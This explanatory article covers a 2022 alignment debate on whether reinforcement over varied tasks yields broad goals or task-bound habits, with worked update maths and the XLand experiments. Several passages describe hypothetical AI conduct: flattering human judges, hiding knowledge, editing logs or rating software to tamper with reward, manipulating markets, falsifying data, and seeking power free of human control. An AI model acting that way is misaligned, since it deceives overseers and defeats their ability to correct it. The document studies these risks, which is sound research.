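# Whether reinforcement on many varied tasks produces broad goals or task-bound habits

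## The 2022 disagreement and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. Programs such as AlphaStar (StarCraft) and OpenAI Five (Dota) each learned a single game largely in this way. Developers now apply the same method to large neural networks that write prose, operate computers and repair software, and they can train one network on many different tasks.

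Researchers disagree about what such a network ends up pursuing. It might acquire goals general enough to cover all its tasks, and perhaps to extend beyond any one of them. Or it might acquire many separate habits, each active only in circumstances like those in which it was rewarded. The difference matters for safety because money, access and influence are useful to a system with far-reaching goals whatever task it is doing, and much less useful to a system made of narrow habits. In the summer of 2022, a handful of researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, published conflicting accounts within two months of one another. In this literature, words such as "want" and "pursue" describe how a system selects its actions, and the arguments do not depend on whether it has feelings.

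### Policies, episodes and rewards

Researchers call a trained network a policy when they treat it as a rule that turns observations into actions. For a chess program, the observation is the board position and the action is a move. A table that lists one fixed move for every position is also a policy, so the word does not imply a plan or an intention.

An episode is one bounded stretch of training, such as a single game or a single attempt to fix a bug in a program. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) divides an episode into timesteps. At each timestep, the policy receives an observation, takes an action (which may be to do nothing), and then receives a new observation and sometimes a reward. Episodes vary in length, as chess games do.

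The reward is the number that the training process uses to strengthen or weaken the behaviour that came before it. It can come from a human judge, from a game's own scoring, or from another model. Rewards that arrive later usually count for a little less. If the episode ends at step *T*, and γ is a number just below 1, then the total that counts for the action at step *t* is

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T)

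With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of what it would count for now. The sum stops at *T*, so a policy that repairs software gets credit for the repair as judged within the episode, but none for what the software's owner earns from it a year later.

This formula specifies what the training process adds up, but not what the resulting policy aims at, and much of the 2022 dispute is about this difference. The word "reward" makes the difference easy to miss because Cotra uses it for the total up to the end of the episode, while other writers use it for the individual signal that triggers an adjustment.

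### The training recipe

Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described the recipe most fully, under the name "human feedback on diverse tasks". In her story, a fictional company called Magma trains a single network, Alex, to do whatever a scientist or engineer can do from a desk with an ordinary computer. Alex is first pretrained to predict what comes next in large datasets of text, video and other material. It then learns to imitate people, for which Magma could use screen recordings and keystroke logs from its own staff. Next, it goes through reinforcement learning over many episodes and many kinds of work, in an order that Magma's engineers choose so that the skills will carry over to new problems. Alex solves olympiad mathematics problems and gets more reward for quick, correct answers. It writes software, and its score depends on speed, faults and what human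 reviewers think of the style. It plays chess and poker, sometimes with a chance to cheat unseen, and winning by cheating may score much lower than losing honestly. It also answers questions and gives business advice, and the score for the advice may depend partly on how things go when people follow it. People do much of the scoring, though they may defer to an automatic measure such as the points in a game.

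Cotra picked this recipe because every piece of it already existed. Developers had used next-word prediction to build GPT-3, imitation to start training AlphaStar, and reinforcement from human ratings to make language models follow instructions. Alex differs in having a wider and harder range of tasks, more and better data, and a larger network. Cotra did not think the story would come true in this form. She expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and no clear distinction between a model in the laboratory and a model in use.

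### The texts of July to September 2022

Cotra's essay, published in July, argued that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, the recipe works well enough to automate research, and safety work only corrects bad behaviour that people can see. She claimed that a capable enough Alex would come to understand how its training works and would do whatever scored best, including telling its judges what they wished to hear. She called this "playing the training game", and illustrated it with an Alex trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would score better by hiding what it knew about the solar system.

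Later that month, Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He objected to the textbook description of a trained agent as something that tries to maximise reward. He argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that those computations are mostly about the task. He imagined a person who presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The robot may later learn that the button triggers the reinforcement. Turner saw no reason for it to try to get the button pressed, since training had strengthened computations about trash, not buttons.

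He used "reward optimizer" strictly, to mean a policy that reliably chooses the reward without the finished task over the finished task without the reward. A policy can therefore collect a great deal of reward without being a reward optimizer. But he thought generally intelligent agents would probably have some weaker interest in reward. He also thought a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward in every task, while a habit useful only in mazes would be strengthened only in mazes.

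In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (11 August 2022), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, restated the older worries about misaligned AI for readers who knew machine learning. He described an imagined training process and credited the framing to Cotra. He wrote that systems that surpass people across many important tasks would probably pursue goals that are very undesirable from a human point of view, unless people took substantial steps to prevent it. He based this conclusion on goals that a policy learns on small tasks and then applies at a much larger scale.

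In early September, Turner and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, published their essay on shards. A shard is a set of learned influences on decisions that grew out of similar past rewards and becomes active in similar contexts. CHAI's short summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, gives the example of a person whose friend smiles at them. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard", which pushes the person towards spending time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

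The essay belongs to *Shard Theory*, a series by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) that also includes the essay on reward. It is directly about people, and it starts from theories of how the brain learns by prediction and reinforcement. Extending it to artificial networks relies on the similarity between that process and machine training. Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* states the wider aim of explaining how the pattern of rewards relates to the values that any reinforcement learner, human or machine, acquires.

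These texts rely far more on argument than on experiment. Cotra told a deliberately simplified story. Turner described in plain English what training does to a network, but said he was not certain that English concepts fit the adjustments an algorithm makes to millions of numbers. He also limited his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly towards actions that scored well, and he had not yet worked out what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. Cotra's recipe starts from such a model, so Turner's essay on reward does not fully address her case.

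### Heuristics, goals and scope

Ngo's report distinguished two ways a policy can do well, by following heuristics or by pursuing goals, and most of the later discussion is organised around this distinction. A heuristic is a learned link from a kind of situation to a kind of action, with no representation of the outcome. A goal is an outcome that the policy represents as valuable and chooses its actions to bring about.

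We can test whether a policy has a goal by looking at what it does when its usual action stops producing the usual result. For example, one version of a policy that books travel might have learned to fill in every empty field, sort fares by price and click the cheapest. Another might represent the outcome "the traveller is in Lyon by Friday noon" and look for steps that lead there. On an ordinary day, both make the same bookings and earn the same rewards. When a strike grounds the flights, the first still clicks the cheapest fare on the page, while the second looks for a train.

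Ngo thought that most policies of 2022 were following heuristics. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a policy is following heuristics or pursuing a goal. GPT-3 may have written a paragraph on the rules of baseball by choosing each word out of habit, or it may have represented the goal of "a coherent paragraph about baseball" and chosen words to achieve it. We can't tell which from the paragraph alone.

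Suppose a policy does learn a goal on modest training tasks. Ngo asked whether the goal would stay modest, and named four respects in which it could grow. Consider a policy that learned to raise the profit of a simulated shop:

- It might use more resources than training ever gave it, such as a larger budget or more computing power.
- It might seek a higher probability of success. A policy that is already 99 per cent sure of its profit can still lay larger and larger plans to remove the last one per cent of doubt.
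- It might act in a bigger environment, and treat a whole market as it once treated the shop.
- It might plan over longer times, for decades where training had covered a quarter.

None of these requires a new goal, because "more profit" applies unchanged in each case. This is why Ngo took growth in scale seriously. Similarly, children seek the approval of those around them, and some adults go on to seek the approval of millions of strangers or of future generations.

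Later versions of the report, written with two co-authors, used a different term and made a less confident claim. In their position paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) write that advanced systems "could learn" goals that generalise beyond their training, whereas the 2022 text described what such systems would likely do. They also replaced "large-scale" with "broadly-scoped", which describes goals that apply over long times, at large scales, across wide ranges of tasks or in unprecedented situations.

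The new term covers more, because a goal can be broad without being ambitious. A policy that tidies every folder it finds, in every job, has such a goal. The question about varied training is primarily whether goals extend across tasks. Whether they also extend far in time and size needs a separate argument.

Ngo and colleagues also take no firm position on how far existing networks represent goals, and claim only that networks will come to represent them much more over time. They give reasons to expect broadly scoped goals, then assume such goals for the rest of the paper. A reader who doubts this assumption can accept much of what follows about power-seeking and still reject the conclusion.

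### Two simple readings that do not hold

Summarising the dispute as a single overarching goal against a collection of reflexes misstates both sides' positions.

Cotra's argument does not depend on Alex having a single unified goal. She thought it natural that Alex would go on maximising reward after its release into the world, but she also considered the case in which it does not. In that case she pictured "a complex alien psychology" with a number of motives, rooted in its training history by a complicated path. She compared this to human evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced creatures that want sex, companionship, money and prestige. Alex might have a drive to understand parts of the world, a drive to finish certain tasks quickly, or low-level drives that make no sense to people. It might also keep moral rules of its own. Cotra thought her conclusion would still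 hold, because almost any mixture of motives would be easier to satisfy without human control over Alex's rewards. Her argument therefore depends on motives that stay active outside the tasks that formed them, at least some of them far-reaching, but these motives need not agree with one another. Under the definition used by Ngo and colleagues, a policy can likewise have several goals, some in line with human wishes and some not, which interact in new situations.

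Pope and Turner did not deny that a trained agent could plan or care lastingly about things in the world. The trash example in Turner's essay on reward depends on both. In it, reinforcement has strengthened computations that "activate in a broad range of situations" and steer towards a future in which the trash is gone. An intelligent agent of this kind would foresee that pressing its own reward button might make it stop caring about trash, and would leave the button alone to protect the outcome it already favours.

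Turner went further in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). The paper describes a hypothetical case in which fairly simple methods yield an AI that keeps acquiring and producing diamonds. It starts with a pretrained network and adds imitation, then reinforcement, so it is much closer to Cotra's recipe than the essay on reward is. The AI has a lasting but not all-consuming interest in real diamonds. Turner thought it would be extremely hard to produce an agent that optimises only one quantity.

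Both sides expected training to produce several motives, and expected capable systems to plan. They disagreed about how widely each motive would apply, whether something common to all the tasks (reward, or an outcome useful in every task) would come to dominate, and how far the resulting motives would extend beyond the training tasks.

Good behaviour in training is little evidence of who is right, as Cotra herself stressed. She argued that once Alex understands its situation, many different goals would lead to the same conduct in the laboratory, because scoring well would best serve each of them. The accounts differ in their predictions only where training has left the policy some freedom. The entries below follow from the premises of the 2022 texts, though none of the authors presented them in this form. An Alex with many motives would fall between the last two columns, because its priorities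 would compete as shards do, but some of its motives would outlast the task.

| | Reward-seeking | Broadly scoped goals | Shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of task | The policy works out how the task will be scored and aims at the score | The policy pursues an old goal by new means | The policy acts on whichever shards the situation resembles, and unevenly where it resembles none |
| After the task is done | The policy stops, unless it can still protect or raise the score | The policy goes on acting if money, access or time would serve the goal later | Most influences fade with the context, though a strong shard may still guide plans for the thing it concerns |
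| Consistency across contexts | The aim stays the same and the conduct changes with the scorer | Priorities stay the same, unless the policy has reason to hide them | Priorities shift with the cues that are present |

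## What a reward strengthens inside a network

The simplest reinforcement methods, called policy-gradient methods, change a network by a one-line rule. Much of the argument over what goals a policy acquires depends on how one interprets that rule. Ronald Williams published an early version, REINFORCE, in 1992. OpenAI later used a refinement of it, PPO, to train language models on human ratings.

### One update, step by step

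Suppose the policy is in situation *s*, takes action *a* and earns reward *R*. The training process then changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, by

Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ is all the weights and Δθ is the change in them. The learning rate α is a small constant that keeps any single experience from altering the network too much. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The last part, the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the log-probability would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Because of the logarithm, raising a probability from 1 to 2 per cent counts as much as raising it from 40 to 80. Without it, the process would favour some actions merely because the policy already takes them often.

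The reward appears in the formula once, as a multiplier. It scales the weight changes and reverses them if it is negative, but the gradient determines which weights change and in what proportion. When an episode contains many actions, the algorithm repeats the calculation for each one, replacing *R* with G(t), the discounted total of the rewards that follow. An action that contributed nothing therefore still gets credit if a reward happens to come after it, and only averaging over many episodes separates such actions from the useful ones.

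A toy version of Turner's trash-collecting robot shows the effect. Its network has three inputs, each on (1) or off (0): trash is in view, a blue wall is in view, and the network predicts that a point is coming. Each input has one weight, and *z* is the sum of the weights of the inputs that are on. The robot grabs with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When it grabs, the gradient entry is one minus that probability for each input that is on and zero for each input that is off.

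All three weights start at zero, so the robot grabs half the time. In a blue room with trash on the floor, it happens to grab and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the weights for trash and for the blue wall both rise to 0.5. The weight for the predicted point stays at zero because the network was not predicting a point when the robot grabbed. The robot will now grab 73 per cent of the time in the same scene, and in a blue room with no trash it will grab at the bare floor 62 per cent of the time.

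The update increased the weights for the wall and the trash equally, because both were in view. It left the weight for the prediction of a point unchanged, because that input was off. Had it been on, its weight would also have risen by 0.5. So an update can strengthen a link that runs through the idea of reward, but only if the network was already representing reward when it acted.

People often shorten this to the claim that reward strengthens whatever computations produced the action. Turner originally put it much the same way in his essay, but he corrected the wording in November 2022 because it is not true in general. In the toy example, the robot grabbed the trash by chance, and the update still built two links. If earlier penalties had pushed the trash weight down to −2, the robot would grab only 12 per cent of the time, and a rewarded grab would raise the weight to about −1.1, weakening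 a computation that had worked against the action. Turner's revised claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The update acts on anything in the network that could have made the action more likely, and an idea of reward is only one candidate.

These updates point towards higher expected reward when averaged over all the episodes a policy might generate. Textbooks that describe reinforcement learning as maximising reward are therefore right about the training process, but not necessarily about the network it produces.

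### Turner's claim and Ngo's reply

*Reward is not the optimization target* predicts that trained networks will not primarily value reward. In it, Turner treats reward as a schedule of reinforcement that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", whereas engineers usually treat it as a measure of how good an outcome is, so that a tidy room is worth a certain number of points. He proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid its pleasant associations. He concluded that designers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, and should ask what kind of thinking a given schedule of rewards will build.

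Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts that led to it more likely in similar situations. These are thoughts such as that it will be fun to see friends, that the shop is close, and that a slice near the mouth is ready to bite. None of them is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought and made the person slightly more like someone who lives for reward. Turner accepted that this can happen but regarded it as one route among several, and noted that even then the reward would also strengthen ordinary thoughts about getting to the shop.

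He answered the suggestion that a network might think about reward from the start by saying that a robot in a blue room might just as well think about blue walls. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because training in a white room can separate trash from wall colour. In the toy network, a rewarded grab there would raise the trash weight to about 0.88 and leave the wall's weight at 0.5. Reward, however, accompanies every rewarded action, so if the network contains an accurate prediction of reward that feeds into its choices, every rewarded task will strengthen that prediction.

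Turner's better argument was about timing. He expected a network to learn about trash long before it learned about reward, just as children care about their friends before they hear of the brain's reward system. By the time it understood reward, it would have other interests to protect. He no longer applies this argument to language models, because pretraining teaches them the concept of reward before reinforcement begins. He also named human beings as the strongest evidence against his view. Some people care a great deal about the feeling of reward, and he guessed that most people who weren't very hungry would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating it than eat it without feeling the pleasure.

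Ngo had come to a similar view some time before, but he replied in the comments that Turner had "stated it far too strongly". He thought that fewer researchers were making the mistake than Turner supposed. He objected in particular to Turner's conclusion that any reasoning built on reward optimisation was suspect until someone found other support for it, because that conclusion assumes that the people reasoning this way had confused the training process with the trained network. Turner answered that he had considered whether most of them already understood the distinction and had judged it unlikely from what they wrote. Neither offered more than impressions of the field. Ngo still thought there was good reason to study possible reward-seeking policies, because training reinforces policies for getting high reward.

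### From reflex to plan

Reward may build habits of thought about the task. In their essay on shards, Pope and Turner use the example of a baby and a pouch of juice to explain how such habits could grow into something like a goal.

A baby's brain has a built-in circuit that triggers a reward when there is sugar in the mouth. When the baby waves its arms about, gets hold of a pouch and tastes juice, the reward strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before. After some repetitions, the baby reflexively grabs a pouch in front of it and drinks, though at this stage the reflex is only a heuristic.

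Meanwhile the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see and hear next, so it builds a rough model of the room, including things out of sight. Suppose the model places a juice pouch behind the baby. The baby happens to turn around, sees the pouch, and grabs it by the old reflex. The reward now strengthens not only the grab but also turning around when the model places juice behind the baby. According to CHAI's summary of the theory, the brain also generalises the thoughts it credits for the reward, so a lesson from one room can carry over to another.

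Over many such episodes, the juice habits become tied to the baby's model of the world. The baby can already predict what its movements will do, so choosing a movement because it is predicted to bring juice into view is only a small further step. Reward strengthens this step too, and the result is crude planning. By then the juice habits have become a shard that represents an outcome and steers towards it. A shard can therefore contain a goal in the full sense, though the goal affects behaviour mainly when something brings juice to mind.

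Other shards grow at the same time, such as one for friendly adults. A baby that turned towards the juice, then the adult, then back to the juice would get neither, so learning tends to remove this dithering and the brain has to settle on one plan. Pope and Turner describe this process as bidding. When the juice-shard is active, it raises the probability of plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, and may lower the probability of others. The brain then follows the plan with the most support. Researchers also disagree about whether shards that bid in this way eventually merge into a single objective.

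The juice-shard steers the baby toward juice, but there is no particular reason it would steer the baby toward stimulating the sugar circuit. The baby had no concept of the circuit, so the decisions that led to reward, and were strengthened by it, used the concept of juice instead. An adult who loves juice would have the same reason to refuse a wire into that circuit as Turner's robot has to leave its reward button alone.

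The story explains how a habit could come to refer to things in the world. It gives the least detail on how habits become a planner, the step that matters most for a capable AI. It also relies on people as evidence. Paul Christiano, who then led the non-profit Alignment Research Center, doubted that human desires come mainly from reinforcement. He said that the details of people's fear of death, or of their wish for their children to succeed, do not look like the product of a reward circuit alone. If he is right, the fact that people rarely live for reward is weak evidence about a network trained only on reward.

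### Methods that look ahead

The policy-gradient update adjusts tendencies without searching for the best action. Other methods, such as the textbook method of value iteration, do search. Value iteration keeps an estimate of the value of every possible state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. Turner imagined a drug on the other side of the world that carries an enormous reward. After enough rounds, the high value would spread back to the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to get the drug. He pointed out that guarantees of this kind rest on conditions that real learners do not meet, such as trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy a robot.

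Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, thought Turner was leaving out the most important methods. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, combines a network that estimates who will win with a search through possible moves. Gwern argued that the combined system optimises the reward, because more search corrects the network's mistakes until the actual result of the game decides the choice. Programs of this type sacrifice pieces or territory when they are ahead, since that makes the win safer and their reward doesn't depend on the margin. Turner replied that the search relies on learned estimates, so the system might be aiming at something that had only accompanied winning in the past. He said he would call reward the target if the search worked mostly on the reward itself. Gwern's case looks stronger for board games, because the rules are known exactly and a deep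 enough search reaches the end of the game. An agent working in a company's computer systems has no exact model of its surroundings, so more search may not correct its errors.

In September 2023 Turner added a note to the essay that limits it to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. Gwern's other argument applies even there. If engineers train a small network without memory on a game with two levers, where only the left one gives a reward, it learns to pull left. If they then move the reward to the right lever and freeze the network's weights, it keeps pulling left. If they resume training, it slowly unlearns the old answer. Next, they use the same training method on a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and they switch the rewarded lever many times during training. With its weights frozen, this network changes levers after a few pulls without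 a reward. The updates still strengthened only actions in situations, but they produced a procedure for finding the reward.

This shows that simple reinforcement can produce a network that pursues reward, so we can infer little about the finished policy from the fact that an update contains no idea of reward. The example doesn't refute Turner's prediction, though. The engineers feed the rewards to the network as observations. Also, a reward optimizer in Turner's sense prefers the reward to the finished task, and the lever game has no task apart from the payout, so the network never has to choose between them.

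### Selection by score

Christiano's main objection was that a long period of training favours networks that score well, whatever drives them. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task, so training should tend to find the reward-seeking policy over time.

Turner had anticipated a version of this argument. Like Cotra, he cited evolution as a case where selecting for something did not produce creatures that aim at it. He added that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. For example, if an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

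That reply depends on the word "exactly". Christiano answered that the reward would have to match the completed task perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Suppose a human judge wrongly rejects good work in 2 episodes out of 100. A policy that always does the work properly averages a reward of 0.98, while one that works equally well but also shapes its reports to suit the judge can reach 1.00. The difference is small, but it favors the second policy for as long as training continues.

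Training can exploit the difference only if the policy sometimes tries what the judge prefers, because the formula gives no credit to actions the policy never takes. What a policy tries early on therefore matters a good deal. If reward and task coincide in the first few hundred episodes, the network may come to aim at the task, the reward or both, and that aim will affect its later exploration. Christiano's argument is strongest for long training with fallible judges and plenty of exploration, while Turner's is strongest for the early stages.

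In *Appendices*, a companion to her Cold Takes essay, Cotra described how a single experiment by the policy could matter. Alex's reward is a number recorded on Magma's servers, and Alex might edit the log of its actions before people review it, or alter the rating software so that a "thumbs down" registers as a "thumbs up". The update uses whatever number the system records, so one successful attempt would reinforce the inclination behind it, and a later penalty might not fully reverse that. She was unsure whether or how often Alex would do such things, and considered them more speculative than ordinary flattery of its judges. For this situation, Turner advised keeping the reward button out of an AI's reach, as one would keep cocaine out of a crib, until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do to its own values.

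### What would change Cotra's mind

Cotra wrote that the best way to persuade her would be to show where her reasoning goes wrong. For readers who prefer experiments, she also described a kind of result that would probably move her views a lot. Researchers would

1. show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red;
2. describe further training that seems to reward the use of this ability, for instance by giving a reward each time the model approaches a red object;
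3. predict that the model will nevertheless do some other particular thing, such as approach purple objects, because training finds that more natural;
4. show that the prediction was correct.

She wanted many such results, in different domains. She argued that anyone who expects a powerful model not to pursue its score is claiming to know a particular way training falls short of the best-scoring policy, and so should be able to predict such shortfalls repeatedly. She expected most readers, including those less worried than she was, to think such results would be very hard to produce.

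She was sceptical that experiments on 2022 models could tell her much, since those models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. She compared researchers who study them to aliens who learn that a human spaceship will arrive in ten years and try to judge the danger by experimenting on mice. She called the comparison deliberately extreme and thought small models offered more hope than it suggests.

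An experiment that Cold Takes discusses in another context resembles Cotra's test. Researchers trained an agent to collect a gem in a maze, and the gem was always yellow. When they later offered it a choice between a gem of another color and a different yellow object, it went for the yellow object. The result supports Turner's point about red goals, because the agent had learned to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. It doesn't meet Cotra's standard, because going for yellow still earned the agent the best score in training, and her test requires a model that leaves reward uncollected in a way that someone predicted.

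Shard theory could not supply such predictions in 2022. Turner wrote in the discussion of his essay that he did not know how reward schedules map onto the thinking that develops inside an agent. More recently he has proposed a test of his own claim. He would consider its strong form refuted if ordinary reinforcement, with no instruction to maximise reward, produced a system that chose a higher reward signal over finishing the task in more than 70 per cent of clear choices across varied tasks. The system would also have to interfere with the signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns the reward. Merely finding an unintended way to complete its tasks would not count.

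## Why varied tasks might favour general goals over separate habits

When a network trains on one task, reward strengthens both a habit that suits only that task and a disposition that would suit any task, because both are active whenever the reward arrives. Training on many tasks reinforces the general disposition across all of them, but each habit only on the tasks it suits. Two arguments from 2022 conclude that the general disposition then has the advantage. Cotra argued that a policy cannot memorise enough habits to cover a very varied set of tasks, so planning works better. Ngo argued that the goals that carry over best to new situations will probably be the ones that training reinforced in many environments.

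### Where memorised habits run out

Cotra was replying to a more hopeful view, held by some researchers, that varied training makes a model more likely to behave as its designers intend, because each new kind of situation eliminates some of the unintended rules that would have fitted a narrower set. An AI whose raters are all software engineers at one company might learn to exploit what those engineers overlook. If the raters differ widely in knowledge and outlook, their errors might cancel out, and plain honesty might satisfy them all. Designers could also invent odd cases, such as having a Republican score the model's conversations with a Democrat.

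In her appendices on Cold Takes, Cotra granted that an AI unsure who would judge it might often be less manipulative. But she expected variety to change its tactics but not its aim. It could look for clues about its rater's politics and knowledge, guess whether an episode was a tricky one, and fall back on flattery, which works on most people.

She then argued that variety could make matters worse. In a narrow set of tasks, a policy loses little reward by following simple rules that have worked before. Engineers could conceivably choose those tasks so that being helpful, honest and harmless always earned the most reward, though she thought this would be difficult. In a very varied set with many tricky episodes, no short list of rules covers every case. A policy that works out how to score well in each episode should earn more reward than one that does something "basically reasonable", and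 its advantage should grow with the share of episodes unlike earlier ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that memorised habits always succeed in familiar episodes and always fail in unfamiliar ones, while planning succeeds 90 per cent of the time in both. If 5 per cent of episodes are unfamiliar, habits succeed 95 per cent of the time overall, which is better than planning. If 30 per cent are unfamiliar, habits succeed only 70 per cent of the time, and planning is better. But in that second case, a policy that used habits in familiar episodes and planning in unfamiliar ones would succeed 97 per cent of the time, more often than either method alone. Varied tasks therefore reward learning to plan, but they don't reward dropping habits.

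Variety also does not determine what the policy plans for. Cotra describes a policy that plans how to get the most reward. A policy that plans how to do its assigned task would cope with unfamiliar episodes just as well, unless doing the task and getting the most reward require different actions.

### Ngo's three kinds of goal

Ngo began with goals that belong to a single task. A policy that trains on the stock market and comes to value profitable trades might manipulate the market illegally. One that learns to value compelling scientific results might falsify data. These worried him less than goals that a policy would take with it into new work, and he described three kinds that would go together with reward almost everywhere:

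- Goals that designers deliberately try to reward in every task, such as obedience and honesty. Ngo's early example was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human ratings. It followed instructions much more consistently than the original.
- Goals that fit the way people judge the work. If raters in every field mark answers by how convincing they sound, a policy may learn to sound convincing, or to look productive, whatever the truth. Language models went on inventing plausible false answers even after reinforcement towards honesty.
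- Goals that help with almost any task, such as curiosity, control over one's surroundings, or money. Designers would want a policy to pursue these only as steps towards something else.

Adding law, medicine and programming to a curriculum strengthens all of these goals, but adding new ways of judging the work strengthens only some of them. If some tasks are graded by running the finished program and checking its output, sounding convincing no longer earns reward on those tasks. Honesty still does, and money stays useful whoever the judge is.

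Ngo expected some task-bound goals to develop alongside the general ones early in training. He thought that intended goals would drive most behaviour at that stage, because people would notice and penalise exceptions. He also thought that goals acquired early might stay strong, as curiosity and territoriality have in people since our animal ancestors evolved them.

### A toy calculation

A small sum shows why repetition across tasks might matter so much. It is an illustration only, and none of the 2022 texts contains it. Suppose that the strength of a policy's inclination towards an action in task *i* is

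score in task *i* = w_i + s·v

The weight *w_i* operates only in task *i*, so it stands for a habit. The weight *v* operates in every task through some feature that all the tasks share, and *s* is how strongly the network represents that feature. All the weights start at zero.

Suppose the policy receives the same reward once in each of *N* tasks. Each task raises its own weight by a small amount η and the shared weight by η·s, so after *N* tasks the shared weight *v* is N·η·s. In any one task, the habit contributes η to the score and the shared part contributes s·v, or s²·N·η, which is s²·N times as much. The strength *s* is squared because a faint feature gets smaller updates and also has less effect when the policy acts.

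| Number of tasks (N) | Strength of the shared feature (s) | Share of the score that comes from the shared weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 50% |

The last column also gives the share of the inclination that would carry over to a new task, where no habit exists yet. After training on a hundred tasks, the policy would keep almost all of the inclination if the shared feature were strong, but only a fifth if it were faint. Variety favours a general disposition only to the extent that the network represents the tasks as having something in common. A network that handled every task, from chess to spreadsheets, in an entirely separate way would learn a separate habit for each.

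For variety to favour a general goal, the shared feature has to call for the same action throughout. If it calls for opposite actions in half the tasks, the updates cancel and *v* stays near zero, which is how variety can remove a misleading cue. Real updates also shrink as an action becomes likely. Under the rule used for the trash robot's grabbing, with *s* and the learning rate both at 1, three tasks in a row would raise their own weights by 0.50, 0.38 and 0.29. Later tasks form weaker habits because the shared weight already makes the action more likely. The earliest task keeps the strongest habit, which fits Ngo's remark about goals acquired early.

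Repetition across varied tasks favours whatever works in all of them. That might be a represented outcome, but it might equally be a rule such as "look around before acting", which is a general heuristic and not a goal.

### Doing what the prompt asks

When an AI assistant is trained on thousands of tasks, the most obvious feature they share is that each opens with a statement of what someone wants done, and the reward depends on doing it. A policy with the goal "do what this prompt asks" would score well on all of them. It would also have to plan, since the prompts differ so much, so it fits both Cotra's argument and Ngo's.

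This goal can apply to any subject, but its content comes from the prompt and no longer applies once the task is done. A policy with only this goal might still gather more resources than a task needs, to be surer of finishing it, but it would have no reason to keep them for later. Training on varied tasks therefore does not directly favour goals that extend over years.

In 2021, DeepMind trained agents under almost exactly this arrangement in a simulated world called XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes three-dimensional landscapes with ramps, coloured floors, movable objects and up to three players. For each episode, software generates a landscape and gives each player a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The goals combine a few relations (being near, on, seeing, holding, and the negation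 of each) with "and" and "or". A player earns one point for every step at which its goal is met, and the episode ends after 900 steps, or two minutes. The agent has a first-person view of the scene and is given its own goal, but it does not see its reward or the other players' goals.

The final agent had trained on about 700,000 different games. The training software kept replacing tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent. When the researchers switched this selection off in one comparison, performance fell by about 65 per cent, so variety alone was not enough.

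Stooke and colleagues then tested the agent on 11,746 tasks it had not trained on. It earned at least some reward in 95 per cent of them, including every task that a person could have done. The others were impossible, mostly because they required an opponent to pick something up or stand on a particular floor. The agent also played recognisable versions of capture the flag and hide and seek, neither of which had appeared in training. About half an hour of further training on a new task often improved its performance greatly, while an agent trained from scratch often failed completely.

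The agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations is more direct evidence on the question. In one puzzle, it had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It kept moving the cubes and looking at the result until, after about fifty seconds, it found an arrangement that worked and stopped. It could not see its reward, so it had to recognise success from the scene. In another test, the researchers put the target on an upper floor with no ramp, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues suggested that the agent might have been looking for a ramp under the objects, or might simply have had a habit of disturbing things when it was stuck.

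The XLand paper described some behaviours as generally useful without being the best choice for any particular task. Whatever its own goal, the agent would seek out another player to see what that player was doing. It would also remove from play anyone holding an object relevant to its goal, whatever that player intended. Both behaviours fit the definition of a broad heuristic. Ngo cited the XLand agents as an early example of learning things that are useful everywhere, and he too called what they had learned heuristics.

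In one XLand episode, the agent looks much more like a policy with a goal. It could succeed in any of three ways, and it first set out to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. Then it saw a yellow sphere and put the pyramid next to that instead, which also counted as success. Its internal estimate of the value of that option rose sharply just before it changed course. So the agent represented outcomes, compared them and chose between them. But the researchers had built a component into the network to compare the options in a stated goal, and they supplied a goal at the start of every episode. XLand shows that varied training can produce a policy that adopts whatever goal it receives. It gives little information about the goals a policy would form if nobody supplied one, and its two-minute episodes were too short to reveal a long-lasting one.

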